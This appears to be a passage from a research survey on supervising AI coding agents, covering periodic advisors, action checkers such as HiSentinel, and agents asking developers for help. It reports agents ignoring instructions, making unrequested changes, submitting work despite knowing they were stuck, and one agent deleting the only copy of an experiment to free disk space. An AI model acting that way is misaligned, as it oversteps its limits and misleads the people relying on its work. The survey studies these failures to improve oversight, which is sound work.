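| Did not follow instructions | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Made unrequested changes | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Repeatedly misused tools | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Opus followed instructions better but looped more often. The difference in tool use could easily be due to chance. Developers may have given Opus harder work, which would make loops more likely, so the table does not prove the model itself is more prone to them. Either way, a team that switched from Sonnet to Opus would still need the loop check.

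When Wink detected a fault, it sent the agent advice that the user could not see. In one run, a developer asked for a code review with a particular tool, but the agent began reading the changes by hand. It switched to the tool after receiving Wink's advice. The agent recovered in 90.9% of the 5,194 runs that received advice once and in 79.1% of the 5,360 runs that received it more than once. The second group probably contained harder work, so the lower figure does not mean that repeated advice is less effective.

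"Recovery" here means that the fault did not come back in the 15 steps after the advice and the agent made clear progress. A judge model decided this from those steps, the run before the advice, the description of the fault, and the advice itself. For example, an agent that kept rereading the same unchanged file had recovered if it stopped and moved on. Nobody checked whether the agent's code was correct, so it could recover from a loop and then submit a wrong patch.

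The researchers inspected dozens of the judge's decisions and found that about 86% of its "recovered" verdicts were right. If that rate held for all the runs with one piece of advice, the judge correctly identified recovery in about 78% of those runs. It may have missed other recoveries, because it had to answer "not recovered" when unsure.

More importantly, the recovery rates have no comparison group, and agents often correct their own mistakes without advice. A smaller experiment at Meta included a comparison group. Wink reviewed two random sets of runs every five steps but gave advice in only one. It found a fault in 18.6% of reviews in the set without advice and 15.1% in the set with it, a relative fall of about a fifth. This fall is a more realistic measure of the advice's effect than a recovery rate of 90.9%. The result is less certain than the significance test suggests, because the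 test treated every review as independent although each run contributed about five.

Meta then split its live traffic in half for 15 days and switched Wink on for one half. In that half, tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. Running time fell by 4.3%, but that could be due to chance.

These effects are small partly because they average over all sessions, including the majority in which Wink would have found nothing to correct. The test measured effort but not whether the resulting code was better. Wink also made extra work for some users, because advice about ignored instructions sometimes led the agent to end its turn and ask the user what to do.

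### Why advice fails

Nanda and colleagues read a sample of the runs in which the agent had not recovered. In 37%, the agent ignored the advice. In 22% it ended the task too early, in 19% a tool or the editor broke, and in 11% it faced a difficult merge conflict (two incompatible edits to the same code). The researchers attributed the remaining 11% to agents misjudging their own state.

Wang, Ye and colleagues found a different pattern when they traced the causes of 284 failed runs under Cadence.

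| Main cause of failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent accepted good advice but did not carry it out fully | 39.4% |
| The supervisor misdiagnosed the bug | 26.8% |
| The supervisor found the cause but gave flawed or vague advice | 22.9% |
| The run ended before the first review | 8.1% |
| The agent showed no response to good advice | 2.8% |

Agents under Cadence almost never disregarded good advice completely. The two studies' results may be closer than they appear, since Wink's category of ignored advice could include agents that began to follow the advice and then went back to their old approach. The supervisors' tasks also differed. Wink mostly told agents to stop a loop, return to the request or correct a tool call, while Cadence often had to locate the bug. Half of the failures under Cadence came from its own errors in diagnosis or advice. Wang, Ye and colleagues suggest that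 the supervisor keep a checklist of the problems it has raised and block submission until the agent has dealt with each one.

Repeating the advice is a poor substitute for such a check. In one Django run from *Steer, Don't Solve*, the critic commented 13 times. At step 60 it told the agent that it was stuck in a loop, viewing the same code, and pointed to a method that probably contained the fault. At step 100 it gave much the same advice. By then the agent had stopped acting on the comments, and they only added to the history it had to read.

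Because Wink works in the background, its advice sometimes reached an agent that had already recovered. Nanda and colleagues describe this late advice as redundant.

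## Supervisors that check each action before it is executed

A supervisor can check each action the agent proposes before the software carries it out, whereas a periodic review looks at actions the agent has already taken. In the calendar example, such a supervisor would see the faulty change to `next_month` at step 4, before it reached the file.

Checking each action before it is executed can stop a bad edit before later steps build on it. But the supervisor has to judge the action without seeing its result, which is usually the best evidence of whether the action was a good idea. A model without special training does this badly. In the study of failed Terminal-Bench runs by Zhao and colleagues, a monitor that read only the run so far flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before the run became unrecoverable.

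All the supervisors in this section are programs or models.

### Errors that show in the action itself

Fixed rules can catch some errors without prediction. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested rules that take a few milliseconds per shell command. They check that the syntax is valid, the program exists and it accepts the options given. On a set of 9,930 commands, the rules caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. All the false alarms occurred when the checker failed to find an option in the program's documentation.

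An invalid command often produces an error message, so catching it early may save only a step, but an edit can go to the wrong place without any error. If an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file that has since gained a line at the top, the edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. When Althoubi shifted files by one line, edits addressed by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that quoted the old code exactly never landed in the wrong place, because the software refused any edit without a single clear match. But after Althoubi moved or re-indented code, exact matching applied only 17.6% of the edits.

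Such rules cannot tell whether the intended change is right. The calendar edit would pass all of them.

### Allow, redirect or pause

Judging the change itself takes a model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, describe HiSentinel, a small language model that reads the task, the run so far and the proposed action. (They are a different team from the one that studied Terminal-Bench failures.) HiSentinel then makes one of three choices:

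- **Allow:** the software executes the action unchanged.
- **Redirect:** the software withholds the action and sends the agent a short message that describes the problem and suggests a minimal correction. The agent then proposes another action.
- **Pause:** the run stops while HiSentinel asks a person for missing information, permission or a preference.

HiSentinel is meant to raise the chance that the agent completes the task, not to correct every flaw. It should allow clumsy but harmless commands, and it should not intervene when the agent has noticed its own mistake and started to fix it.

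### Labels written with hindsight

To train HiSentinel, the researchers built SWE-Intervene, a dataset of 6,923 decision points from recorded coding-agent runs. Each one preserves the situation just before an action. GPT-5.5 labelled them under guidelines written by people, and it could see how the run continued. For each possible intervention, it had to consider three questions:

1. Does the problem seriously threaten the task, or is the action merely untidy?
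2. Has the agent already recognised the problem and begun a reasonable recovery?
3. What loss would an intervention prevent, or what obstacle would it remove?

Human reviewers then audited the 2,252 interventions that GPT-5.5 had proposed and rejected 570 (25.3%). Most of the rejected interventions responded to flaws the agent could recover from or problems it was already fixing, or paused the agent before it needed human input. So even with a strong model that could see the rest of the run, about a quarter of the proposed interventions were unjustified. The audit focused on proposed interventions, so it would have caught few cases where GPT-5.5 labelled a harmful action as acceptable.

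Moments when the agent should pause are rare in ordinary runs. The researchers found more of them in SWE-chat, a collection of sessions between agents and real developers, by looking for points where the agent had asked the developer a question. They removed the question and its answer but kept the situation that had made the question necessary.

### A teacher that sees the future and a student that does not

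Training uses two models. The teacher, Qwen3-Coder-30B, reads what happened in the recorded run both before and after the point being judged. The student, which becomes HiSentinel, has either 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters and reads only what would be available to a supervisor during a live run. It learns from both the labels and the teacher's confidence.

The teacher can only allow an action or intervene. The researchers left the SWE-chat questions out of the teacher's training because the record after each question already reflects the developer's answer. The student learns from those examples only through their labels.

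Seeing the future does not always improve the teacher's judgment. A gate therefore lets the teacher influence the student on an example only if, after seeing the future, the teacher favours the correct label and gives it a higher probability than it does without seeing the future.

For one training example with a recorded future, the quantity that training tries to make small is

−log p(y | x) + λ × m × τ² × KL(T ‖ S)

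- x is the task, the history and the proposed action, and y is the label. p(y | x) is the probability that the student gives to that label. The first term is zero when this probability is 1 and grows as it falls, so it teaches the student to reproduce the labels.
- T is the pair of probabilities that the teacher gives to "allow" and "intervene" after reading the future. S is the student's matching pair, with its probabilities for redirecting and pausing added together.
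- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far S is from T. It is zero when they are the same.
- m is the gate, which is 1 when the teacher may influence the student and 0 when it may not.
- τ, the temperature, is set to 2. It makes both sets of probabilities less extreme, so that the student learns how sure the teacher is as well as what it chose. Multiplying by τ² makes up for the weaker training signal that this softening causes.
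- λ sets the weight of the teacher's view against that of the label. It rises to at most 0.25.

Suppose the label for an edit is "redirect". The teacher assigns a 60% probability that intervention is right without access to later steps, and 90% with access, perhaps because a test failed two steps later. The gate opens, and training raises the student's combined probability of redirecting or pausing. If the teacher had already assigned 95% without the later steps, the gate would stay closed and the student would be trained on the label alone.

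The researchers trained the wording of the messages separately so that this training could not affect the decision to intervene. In a test of the finished system, evidence from the run supported 76.8% of its messages, and 73.5% of the messages gave the agent something it could act on.

### The Sphinx run

One successful intervention came in a task from Sphinx, the documentation tool. Sphinx generates some pages itself, such as the index, so they have no source file. Listing such a page in a table of contents triggered a warning that the document was missing. The agent had to stop those warnings but keep the ones for documents that really were missing. According to the Sphinx 5.2 release notes, the developers' change made the table of contents accept the names `genindex`, `modindex` and `search`.

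In simplified form, the agent proposed this edit:

```
if the document is missing:
    if Sphinx generates the document:
        pass
    give a warning
```

In Python, `pass` does nothing, so the program would carry on to the warning as before. HiSentinel blocked the edit and asked for a focused correction based on the code. The agent reread that part of the file and moved the check for generated documents ahead of the check for missing ones:

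```
if Sphinx generates the document:
    add it to the contents
else if the document is missing:
    give a warning
```

The final patch passed the benchmark's target test and all nine regression tests. In a separate run without HiSentinel, the agent failed the task.

A check before execution suits this error because the error is visible in the edit's text without running the code.

### Results on 50 tasks

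The main test used SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers tried both sizes of HiSentinel with two open models and the larger size with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Agent's model | Resolved alone | With HiSentinel 0.6B | With HiSentinel 1.7B | Tokens per task, alone | Tokens per task, with 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30% | 36% | 44% | 290,000 | 430,000 |
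| Devstral Small 2 | 20% | 26% | 30% | 1,160,000 | 1,340,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | not tested | 66% | 260,000 | 410,000 |

Most of the gain with Qwen3-Coder seems to come from HiSentinel's training. The same 1.7B model, told to inspect each action but without that training, brought the agent's resolve rate to 32%. SWE-PRM and the critic from *Steer, Don't Solve*, which review every five steps, brought it to between 20% and 32%. SWE-PRM ran on the same two very small models in this comparison, so its result is only weak evidence about periodic review by a strong model. HiSentinel also raised resolve rates on Ask or Assume, a benchmark whose tasks are missing details.

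The token totals probably don't include the tokens HiSentinel reads. Before every action, it rereads up to 16,384 tokens of the run, which added up to about 382,000 tokens per task with Qwen3-Coder. If the total of 430,000 included these, the agent itself would have used only 48,000, a sixth of what it used alone, which seems unlikely. A 1.7B model needs far less computation per token than a large one, but the rereading still takes time and hardware.

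HiSentinel intervened 242 times in the Qwen3-Coder runs, or about five times per task. The researchers had each intervention judged only on what was known beforehand, so that a lucky recovery could not make bad advice look good. They counted 109 interventions as beneficial, 106 as neutral and 27 as harmful. With HiSentinel, the agent solved eight tasks it had failed alone and failed one it had solved, which raised the total solved from 15 to 22. Most of the beneficial and harmful interventions therefore did not change whether a task was solved.

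SWE-PRM, running on the same 1.7B model, intervened 284 times. Only three of those interventions counted as beneficial, and the agent gained one task and lost six.

### How much the evidence can bear

Luck could explain much of a gain of seven tasks out of 50. In the repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, scores on the full 500 tasks typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With only 50 tasks, the same randomness gives a standard deviation of nearly 5 points for one run and about 7 for the difference between two runs. The 14-point gain with Qwen3-Coder is about two standard deviations of that difference. The 6-point gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less than one, and would be unconvincing alone. The evidence is stronger because every combination of agent, benchmark and HiSentinel size improved.

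In a side experiment, the researchers let HiSentinel store intermediate results between steps to save computation, which in principle should affect only rounding. Among 896 calls with identical input, this changed 13 of HiSentinel's choices. The agent then resolved 18 tasks instead of 22, and the researchers abandoned the method. The method may have caused the drop, but so could ordinary variation between runs. If variation was the cause, chance could also account for more than half of the reported gain.

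The labels are another weak point. HiSentinel scored well on held-out examples from SWE-Intervene, with an average F1 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 81.8 out of 100. But GPT-5.5 wrote those labels too, so the score partly measures how well a small model imitates GPT-5.5. On RootSE, a separate benchmark of failed coding runs, HiSentinel picked the exact step annotated as the earliest decisive error in only 9.8% of runs and came within one step in about 16%.

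The labels also depend on what would have happened after a redirect, but a recorded run shows only what followed the action the agent took. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that each label is a judgment made in hindsight, not a measured difference between two outcomes. Researchers could measure that difference by continuing a run many times from the same point, with and without the message. Shen and colleagues continued runs this way, but without any advice. Because each point would need many runs, researchers could cover far fewer than 6,923 decision points.

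### Missed interventions and false alarms

Missed interventions appear to do more damage than false alarms. The researchers trained two weaker versions of HiSentinel, one without a teacher and one with a teacher that could not see the future. Both raised fewer false alarms than the full version but missed more of the needed interventions. Qwen3-Coder resolved 34% of the tasks with the first version and 36% with the second, compared with 44% with the full version.

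The proposed explanation is that an agent can often recognise a harmless false alarm and carry on, losing a step or two. When the supervisor fails to intervene, the bad action goes ahead and later steps depend on it. This is plausible, but the difference is four or five tasks, about as many as were lost when the storage method changed.

The balance shifts if the agent seldom fails. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the change in success rate with a formula much like Jain and Vedam's for restarts:

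p × r − (1 − p) × d

Here p is the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, r is the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d is the share of successes that it turns into failures. Qwen3-Coder alone failed 35 tasks and solved 15. HiSentinel turned 8 of the failures into successes and 1 of the successes into a failure, so r is 23% and d is about 7%. At those rates, intervention helps only if the agent fails more than about 23% of its tasks alone. An agent that resolves 95% alone would lose about 5 percentage points. These figures are only illustrative because the estimate of d is based on one task.

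Whether intervening helps also depends on how well the agent copes with interruption. Vasudev and colleagues tested a monitor with an AUC of 0.94 on non-coding tasks, where it either undid the agent's latest action or added a warning. On a set of questions that require several facts, interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38.5% or lower, while GLM-4.7 lost at most about 4 points. Interrupting Qwen3-8B at random, as often as the monitor would have, did about as much harm as following the monitor's alarms, so the interruptions themselves seem to have caused most of the damage. Nearly all the losses on these questions came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to answer correctly. On simulated household tasks that Qwen3-8B nearly always failed, the warnings raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

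False alarms are a much bigger problem if each one interrupts a person. HiSentinel made about 35 interventions for each additional task resolved. If a developer had to spend two minutes on each intervention, an extra fix would take more than an hour of attention. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks would take an experienced engineer less time than that. A supervisor that sends its alarms to a person therefore needs a stricter threshold than one that sends them to an agent. The HiSentinel experiments don't show where to set this threshold, because a language model played the person who answered the supervisor's questions.

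### Other ways to replace a doubtful action

A supervisor can also replace a doubtful action without sending the agent a message. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score each action the agent proposes. If the score is low, the software draws more proposals from the agent at the same point and executes the one that scores best. The agent never sees the low score, so criticism cannot distract it.

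On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, this raised MiniMax-M2.7's resolve rate from 75.5% to 77.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 72.6% to 74.3%. It drew extra proposals at fewer than 4% of steps. Costs rose by 9% and 13%, not counting the scoring model, which Zou and colleagues treat as free. The gains are small for the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, but the MiniMax baseline is an average of three.

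Checking more often did not help. Comparing alternatives at every step cost two to four times as much as running the agent alone and raised the resolve rate by less than a percentage point, if at all. In a preliminary experiment with one run per setting, MiniMax-M2.7 had a resolve rate of 76.6% when the researchers compared alternatives only as the agent was finishing, and 75.0% when they did so every five steps. When they told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals and that the proposals should be diverse, its resolve rate fell to about 70%.

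The training labels for SWE-Verifier partly address the objection about unobserved alternatives. Zou and colleagues executed several actions from the same point in a run and recorded each result. GPT-5.6 then scored the actions, given these results. The labels are therefore based on a comparison of real consequences, but only immediate ones.

In *Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the supervisor is a model that labels each proposal as critical (needed for a solution), exploratory (likely to reduce uncertainty) or noisy (unproductive or misdirected). It replaces a noisy proposal with its own reasoning and action, which enter the history in place of the agent's. The agent therefore never rereads the mistaken idea, which would stay in the history after ordinary advice. The exploratory label is meant to keep the supervisor from replacing useful searches.

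With the supervisor, the three agents' average scores across six benchmarks were 3.2 to 6.7 points higher than with the best alternative tested, but only one of the six, SWE-bench Pro, consists of repair tasks. The gain was smallest for the strongest agent, which used the same 35-billion-parameter model that the supervisor was built from. The other two agents used much smaller models, so part of their gain may come from a larger model doing some of the work.

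Another approach is to have the agent predict an action's result before the action runs. In *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), the agent states before each action whether the check it is about to run will pass, whether the command will run cleanly, and whether it trusts this forecast. Training rewards the agent for trusting forecasts that turn out to be right and penalises it for trusting wrong ones. During a live run, if the agent predicts failure or distrusts its forecast, the software samples other proposed actions and executes the action with the best forecast.

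Qwen3-32B trained in this way resolved 57.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, 6.2 percentage points more than the same model after matched training without forecasts. This difference measures the effect of training with forecasts. With a 7B model, choosing among proposals raised the success rate further and used about 31% more tokens.

By the end of training, 69% of the forecasts were right, but a correct forecast does not always identify a good action. In the calendar example, the script at step 3 was supposed to crash, because the agent was trying to reproduce the bug. At step 5, the agent could have predicted correctly that every test would pass, and the patch would still have been wrong.

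## When the agent asks a person for help

An agent can also request help itself by stopping to ask a question when it is unsure. HiSentinel's pauses also lead to a question for a person, but HiSentinel, rather than the agent, decides when to ask it. In nearly all the experiments below, a language model stands in for the person and answers from the full bug report, so the experiments test how well agents ask questions but offer little evidence on how busy developers would answer them.

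### What only a person can supply

An agent can find much of what a bug report omits by reading the code, but not what users want in a case that nobody has written down. It also cannot obtain a password it doesn't have or authorise itself to delete a database. It may break an unwritten team convention, such as keeping an old file format working for one customer.

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compared 163 real issues with the developers' discussions and final patches, and found an average of 4.5 unstated requirements per issue. One issue in OpenRefine, a data-cleaning tool, was that importing tab-separated files removed trailing spaces from values even with trimming switched off. The report did not mention that comma-separated imports had to stay as they were, so an agent might reasonably change both and produce a wrong patch. Missing an unstated requirement was the main cause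 of failure in 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, depending on the set-up. The agents could have inferred some of these requirements from the code, so they did not always need to ask a person.

When an agent guesses what an issue means, it often has no later reason to doubt the guess, because it writes its test script to match its own reading and the project's tests may not cover the point.

An agent that guesses wrongly about what it is permitted to do can cause damage that no later patch repairs. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that overstep their limits when given vague instructions for running live systems. The agent described earlier could have asked a person before it deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space.

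### A vague report and what to ask about it

Suppose the user of the calendar library had written only "Monthly events go wrong at the end of the month." For an event that starts on 31 January, the program could skip February, or use 28 February and then return to 31 March. Real calendar programs differ on this, and the code may not show which behavior is intended.

A useful question would be "On which dates in February and March should an event that starts on 31 January fall?" As with Learn2fix's questions, the user can answer without seeing the code, and each answer leads to a different patch. "Can you give me more details?" would probably lead the user to repeat the complaint in other words. "Does `next_month` store the original date?" is more precise, but the user cannot answer it, and the agent can find out by reading the function.

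Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied this difference by removing details from SWE-bench Verified issues and having GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano ask about them. They counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the information and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user can observe, such as the web address in an error message, while unanswerable ones were often about the program's internal state.

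An agent can also uncover a missing requirement by proposing a specific behavior, even if the proposal is wrong. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) describes a task in which a simulated user wanted a function to accept either a set or nothing. Two agents asked which types to accept. One then assumed that callers would always pass the right type. The other proposed converting any other collection into a set, and the user replied that the function should raise an error instead.

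### How much the answers help

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) created vague issues with known answers for *Ambig-SWE* by having GPT-4o summarise all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They told it to convey the general problem but leave out enough detail that an agent could not solve it. The summaries omitted most of the code snippets and error messages. Each agent then worked from the summary alone, from the summary with a chance to ask questions, or from the full issue. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full issue, the developers' comments and the names of the files to change.

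All six models tested resolved significantly more issues when they could ask questions than with the summary alone, by as much as 74% in relative terms, but significantly fewer than with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its resolve rate on the full issues, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%. Two older open models, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59% and 54%. With the answers, Claude Sonnet 4's runs grew from 65 steps to 75.

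The prompt in that test required the agents to ask, so the results measure how much the answers help, not whether the agents can tell when they need them. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) let the system decide whether to ask, again on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified. One agent searches and edits the code, and a second reads the history of the run and looks for missing information, so the first doesn't also have to watch for gaps in its instructions.

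King and Flanigan's agent first decides what kind of issue it has and lists the details it needs, such as the actual behaviour, the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce the bug. It marks missing details as unknown and fills them in by talking with the user before it starts the repair. The user's opening message paraphrases the issue's title, with the critical details removed. To measure the effect of the answers, King and Flanigan also ran 50 tasks in which the reply to every question was that the user was unavailable.

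| Agent | Resolved without answers | Resolved with answers | Resolved with the full issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, single agent (Edwards and Schuster) | 54.8% | 61.2% | just over 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, two agents (Edwards and Schuster) | 54.8% | 69.4% | just over 70% |
| GPT-5-mini (King and Flanigan) | 40% | 68% | not reported |
| GPT-5 (King and Flanigan) | 44% | 58% | not reported |
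| Devstral 2 Small (King and Flanigan) | 32% | 42% | not reported |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B (King and Flanigan) | 26% | 38% | not reported |

On 50 tasks, a difference of 10 to 14 points for any one model could be due to chance, though all four models did worse without answers. On the full 500 tasks, King and Flanigan's agent resolved an average of 46.9% across the four models, compared with 32.9% for ordinary OpenHands, which could message the user but rarely asked for information.

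Figures in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article that summarises Edwards and Schuster's results, show that their two-agent system outperformed an agent that could not ask questions only on tasks where it chose to ask. The system asked no questions on 156 of the 500 tasks and solved 76.9% of them, compared with 77.6% for the agent that could not ask. It asked roughly three questions on each of the other 344 tasks, and the totals imply that it solved 227 of these, compared with 153 for the other agent.

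The two-agent system also asked earlier, with 85% of its questions in the early and middle parts of the run. The single agent left 44% of its questions until late, when it had probably committed to an approach. With the model Kimi K2.6, the two-agent system asked more questions but resolved the same 69.4% of tasks. It asked on 87% of tasks, with nearly nine questions per task.

### Needless questions and missing ones

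An agent can ask for help unnecessarily or fail to ask when it needs help. In everyday use, failing to ask appears to be far more common. King and Flanigan cite the SWE-chat study of real coding sessions, in which developers corrected or rejected the agent's output 44% of the time, while agents asked for clarification only 1% to 2% of the time.

Asking also has drawbacks. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the interruption, the wait for an answer and the loss of trust in an agent that asks too much. In principle, an agent should ask when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs these drawbacks. Suppose a wrong guess would waste 30 minutes of a developer's time and a question would take 3. Asking is then worthwhile if the guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. An agent that is 95% sure should therefore guess, but if guesses made at that confidence are right only 70%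 of the time, each will waste an average of 9 minutes, compared with the 3 minutes a question would take.

An agent does not always need to ask about a missing detail. Pu and colleagues removed information from tasks and ran agents on each version several times. On some versions the agents always failed, on some the results varied, and on others the agents reliably worked out what was missing. The researchers also found that vague wording can be worse than leaving a detail out. An agent that reads "the file" may confidently pick one, but if the task doesn't mention a file, the agent may notice that information is missing.

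When an agent asks too many questions, the important one may go unanswered. In one of King and Flanigan's dialogues, the correct fix was to raise an error for invalid input. GPT-5-mini asked two clear questions. GPT-5 sent a long list of questions, and the simulated user answered only two of them. GPT-5 did not repeat its unanswered question about invalid input, and its patch ignored such input instead of raising an error.

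Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues measured both errors by randomly giving agents either the full issue or the summary and recording whether the agents asked any questions in the first three turns. The neutral prompt told agents to ask if something was unclear, while the strong prompt told them that their success depended on having every relevant detail.

| Model | Asked about a full issue, neutral prompt | Did not ask about a summary, neutral prompt | Asked about a full issue, strong prompt | Did not ask about a summary, strong prompt |
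|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The strong prompt reduced both errors for Claude Sonnet 4. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, it mostly reduced one error while increasing the other, and a milder prompt worked better. Under the strong prompt, Llama asked about nearly everything, DeepSeek asked less than before, and Qwen3 Coder never asked. A prompt that helps one model may therefore be useless or harmful with another.

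The test was also easier than ordinary work in one respect, because a careful reader would notice at once how bare the summaries were. It counted every question about a full issue as needless, although some of the original issues had faulty descriptions.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Some gaps in a task become visible only after the agent has started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built around such gaps, half from SWE-bench Pro and half database queries. People edited each task to contain three to five gaps, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two contradictory requirements. The agent could ask a tool questions, and the tool returned a stored answer if the question addressed one of the gaps and "irrelevant question" otherwise.

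The researchers measured recall (R), the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolved, and precision (P), the share of its questions that addressed a gap. They combined the two in a score called Ask-F1:

2 × P × R / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Its score is only about 14.5%, so an agent cannot score well by asking about everything.

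On the coding tasks, each agent had three attempts, and one success was enough.

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The success rates are very low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 35% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 1.5% of the time. Even with an 80% chance per gap, it would do so only 41% of the time. Recall is a better guide to how an agent would handle a report with one missing fact, but the models still missed most of the gaps.

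Asking everything at the start would not solve the problem. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models read the code first and then asked roughly four questions. They learned about as much as models that immediately asked five or six, some of which the code would have answered.

### Changing how often an agent asks

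*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, tested how instructions affect complete coding products. Codex with GPT-5.5 initially solved 7% of the tasks in three attempts. After the researchers told it that it must ask questions or it would fail, and forbade it to infer missing requirements from the code, it solved 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 3% to only 15% with the best instructions tested, because it kept relying on its own inferences. Every task lacked some required information, so the experiment did not measure how often the same instructions would cause needless questions about a complete report.

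Training can also change how a model asks for help. The original HiL-Bench study trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. On these two numbers alone, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, and a larger penalty would make the model ask less often. A further reward at the end depended on the share of gaps found. Recall, precision and the success rate all improved on new tasks. Training on database queries also improved the model's questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned more than a list of typical gaps.

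*Asking What Matters* trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask relevant, answerable questions. Using the answers to its questions, a separate repair agent resolved 36.8% of the vague issues. GPT-5's questions led to the same resolve rate, but GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions, compared with 3.0 for the smaller model.

An agent can also collect many possible questions and then discard the unnecessary ones. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this gave a better balance between missing necessary questions and asking unnecessary ones than Edwards and Schuster's method did, with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. Edwards and Schuster's method often missed necessary questions in that comparison.

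### Agents that are wrong without knowing it

An agent must notice that it is unsure before it can ask for help. In the failed runs that Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues classified, the GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs. They detected missing information so rarely that access to a person barely changed how they failed. The agent in the original calendar run likewise had no apparent reason to ask about March, since every test had passed.

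Other agents notice a problem but do not ask for help. In 45% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.6 failed to act on what the task required, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found a similar gap with general questions, where models could recognise an ambiguous query when prompted but usually answered it directly.

A supervisor can try to close this gap by requiring the agent to ask for help when it is unsure enough. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 before each action, separately from its confidence in the action, and must ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. This could help an agent that has doubts but keeps working, though it would not help the calendar agent, which would probably rate its uncertainty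 near zero.

An agent's questions are much better evidence of when it needs help than its silence is. Edwards and Schuster's system asked mainly on tasks where the answers helped, so a supervisor has good reason to respond when such a system asks. But the HiL-Bench agents did not ask about most of the gaps in their coding tasks, and a supervisor who waited for their questions would have missed those gaps too.

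## Which guidance helps a repair agent

In the calendar example, a supervisor who decides to advise the agent after it has edited `next_month` at step 4 could say any of the following.

| Kind of guidance | Calendar example |
|---|---|
| Location | "The fault is in `next_month`." |
| Cause | "`next_month` counts from the previous event, so it loses the original day after February." |
| Change | "Work out every date from the original start date." |
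| Missing fact | "The event after 28 February should fall on 31 March." |
| Reminder of the task | "The user wants the whole monthly series to work." |
| Request to reconsider | "Are you sure this is right?" |

Telling the agent where the bug is doesn't help here, because it has already found the function. Telling it the cause of the bug, the change to make, or the fact it is missing would expose the mistake. If it were only asked to reconsider, it might just rerun the tests, which would pass.

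Few experiments compare these kinds of guidance directly, and in most of them a model wrote the advice.

### A full diagnosis before the run

Agents spend much of a run looking for the fault. *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) found that they used an average of 18.5 turns, or 48% of the run, before their first patch. The researchers therefore had a separate model, Qwen3-235B, search the code first and write a diagnosis for the repair agent. This model could view files, search the code and trace imports between files, but could not run tests.

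Each diagnosis gives a file and line numbers, followed by five notes. One example concerns Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. If a program supplied the method name GET as bytes instead of text, the library turned it into the literal text `b'GET'`. The notes were, in short:

- **Location explanation:** `sessions.py` converts the method name with `builtin_str`.
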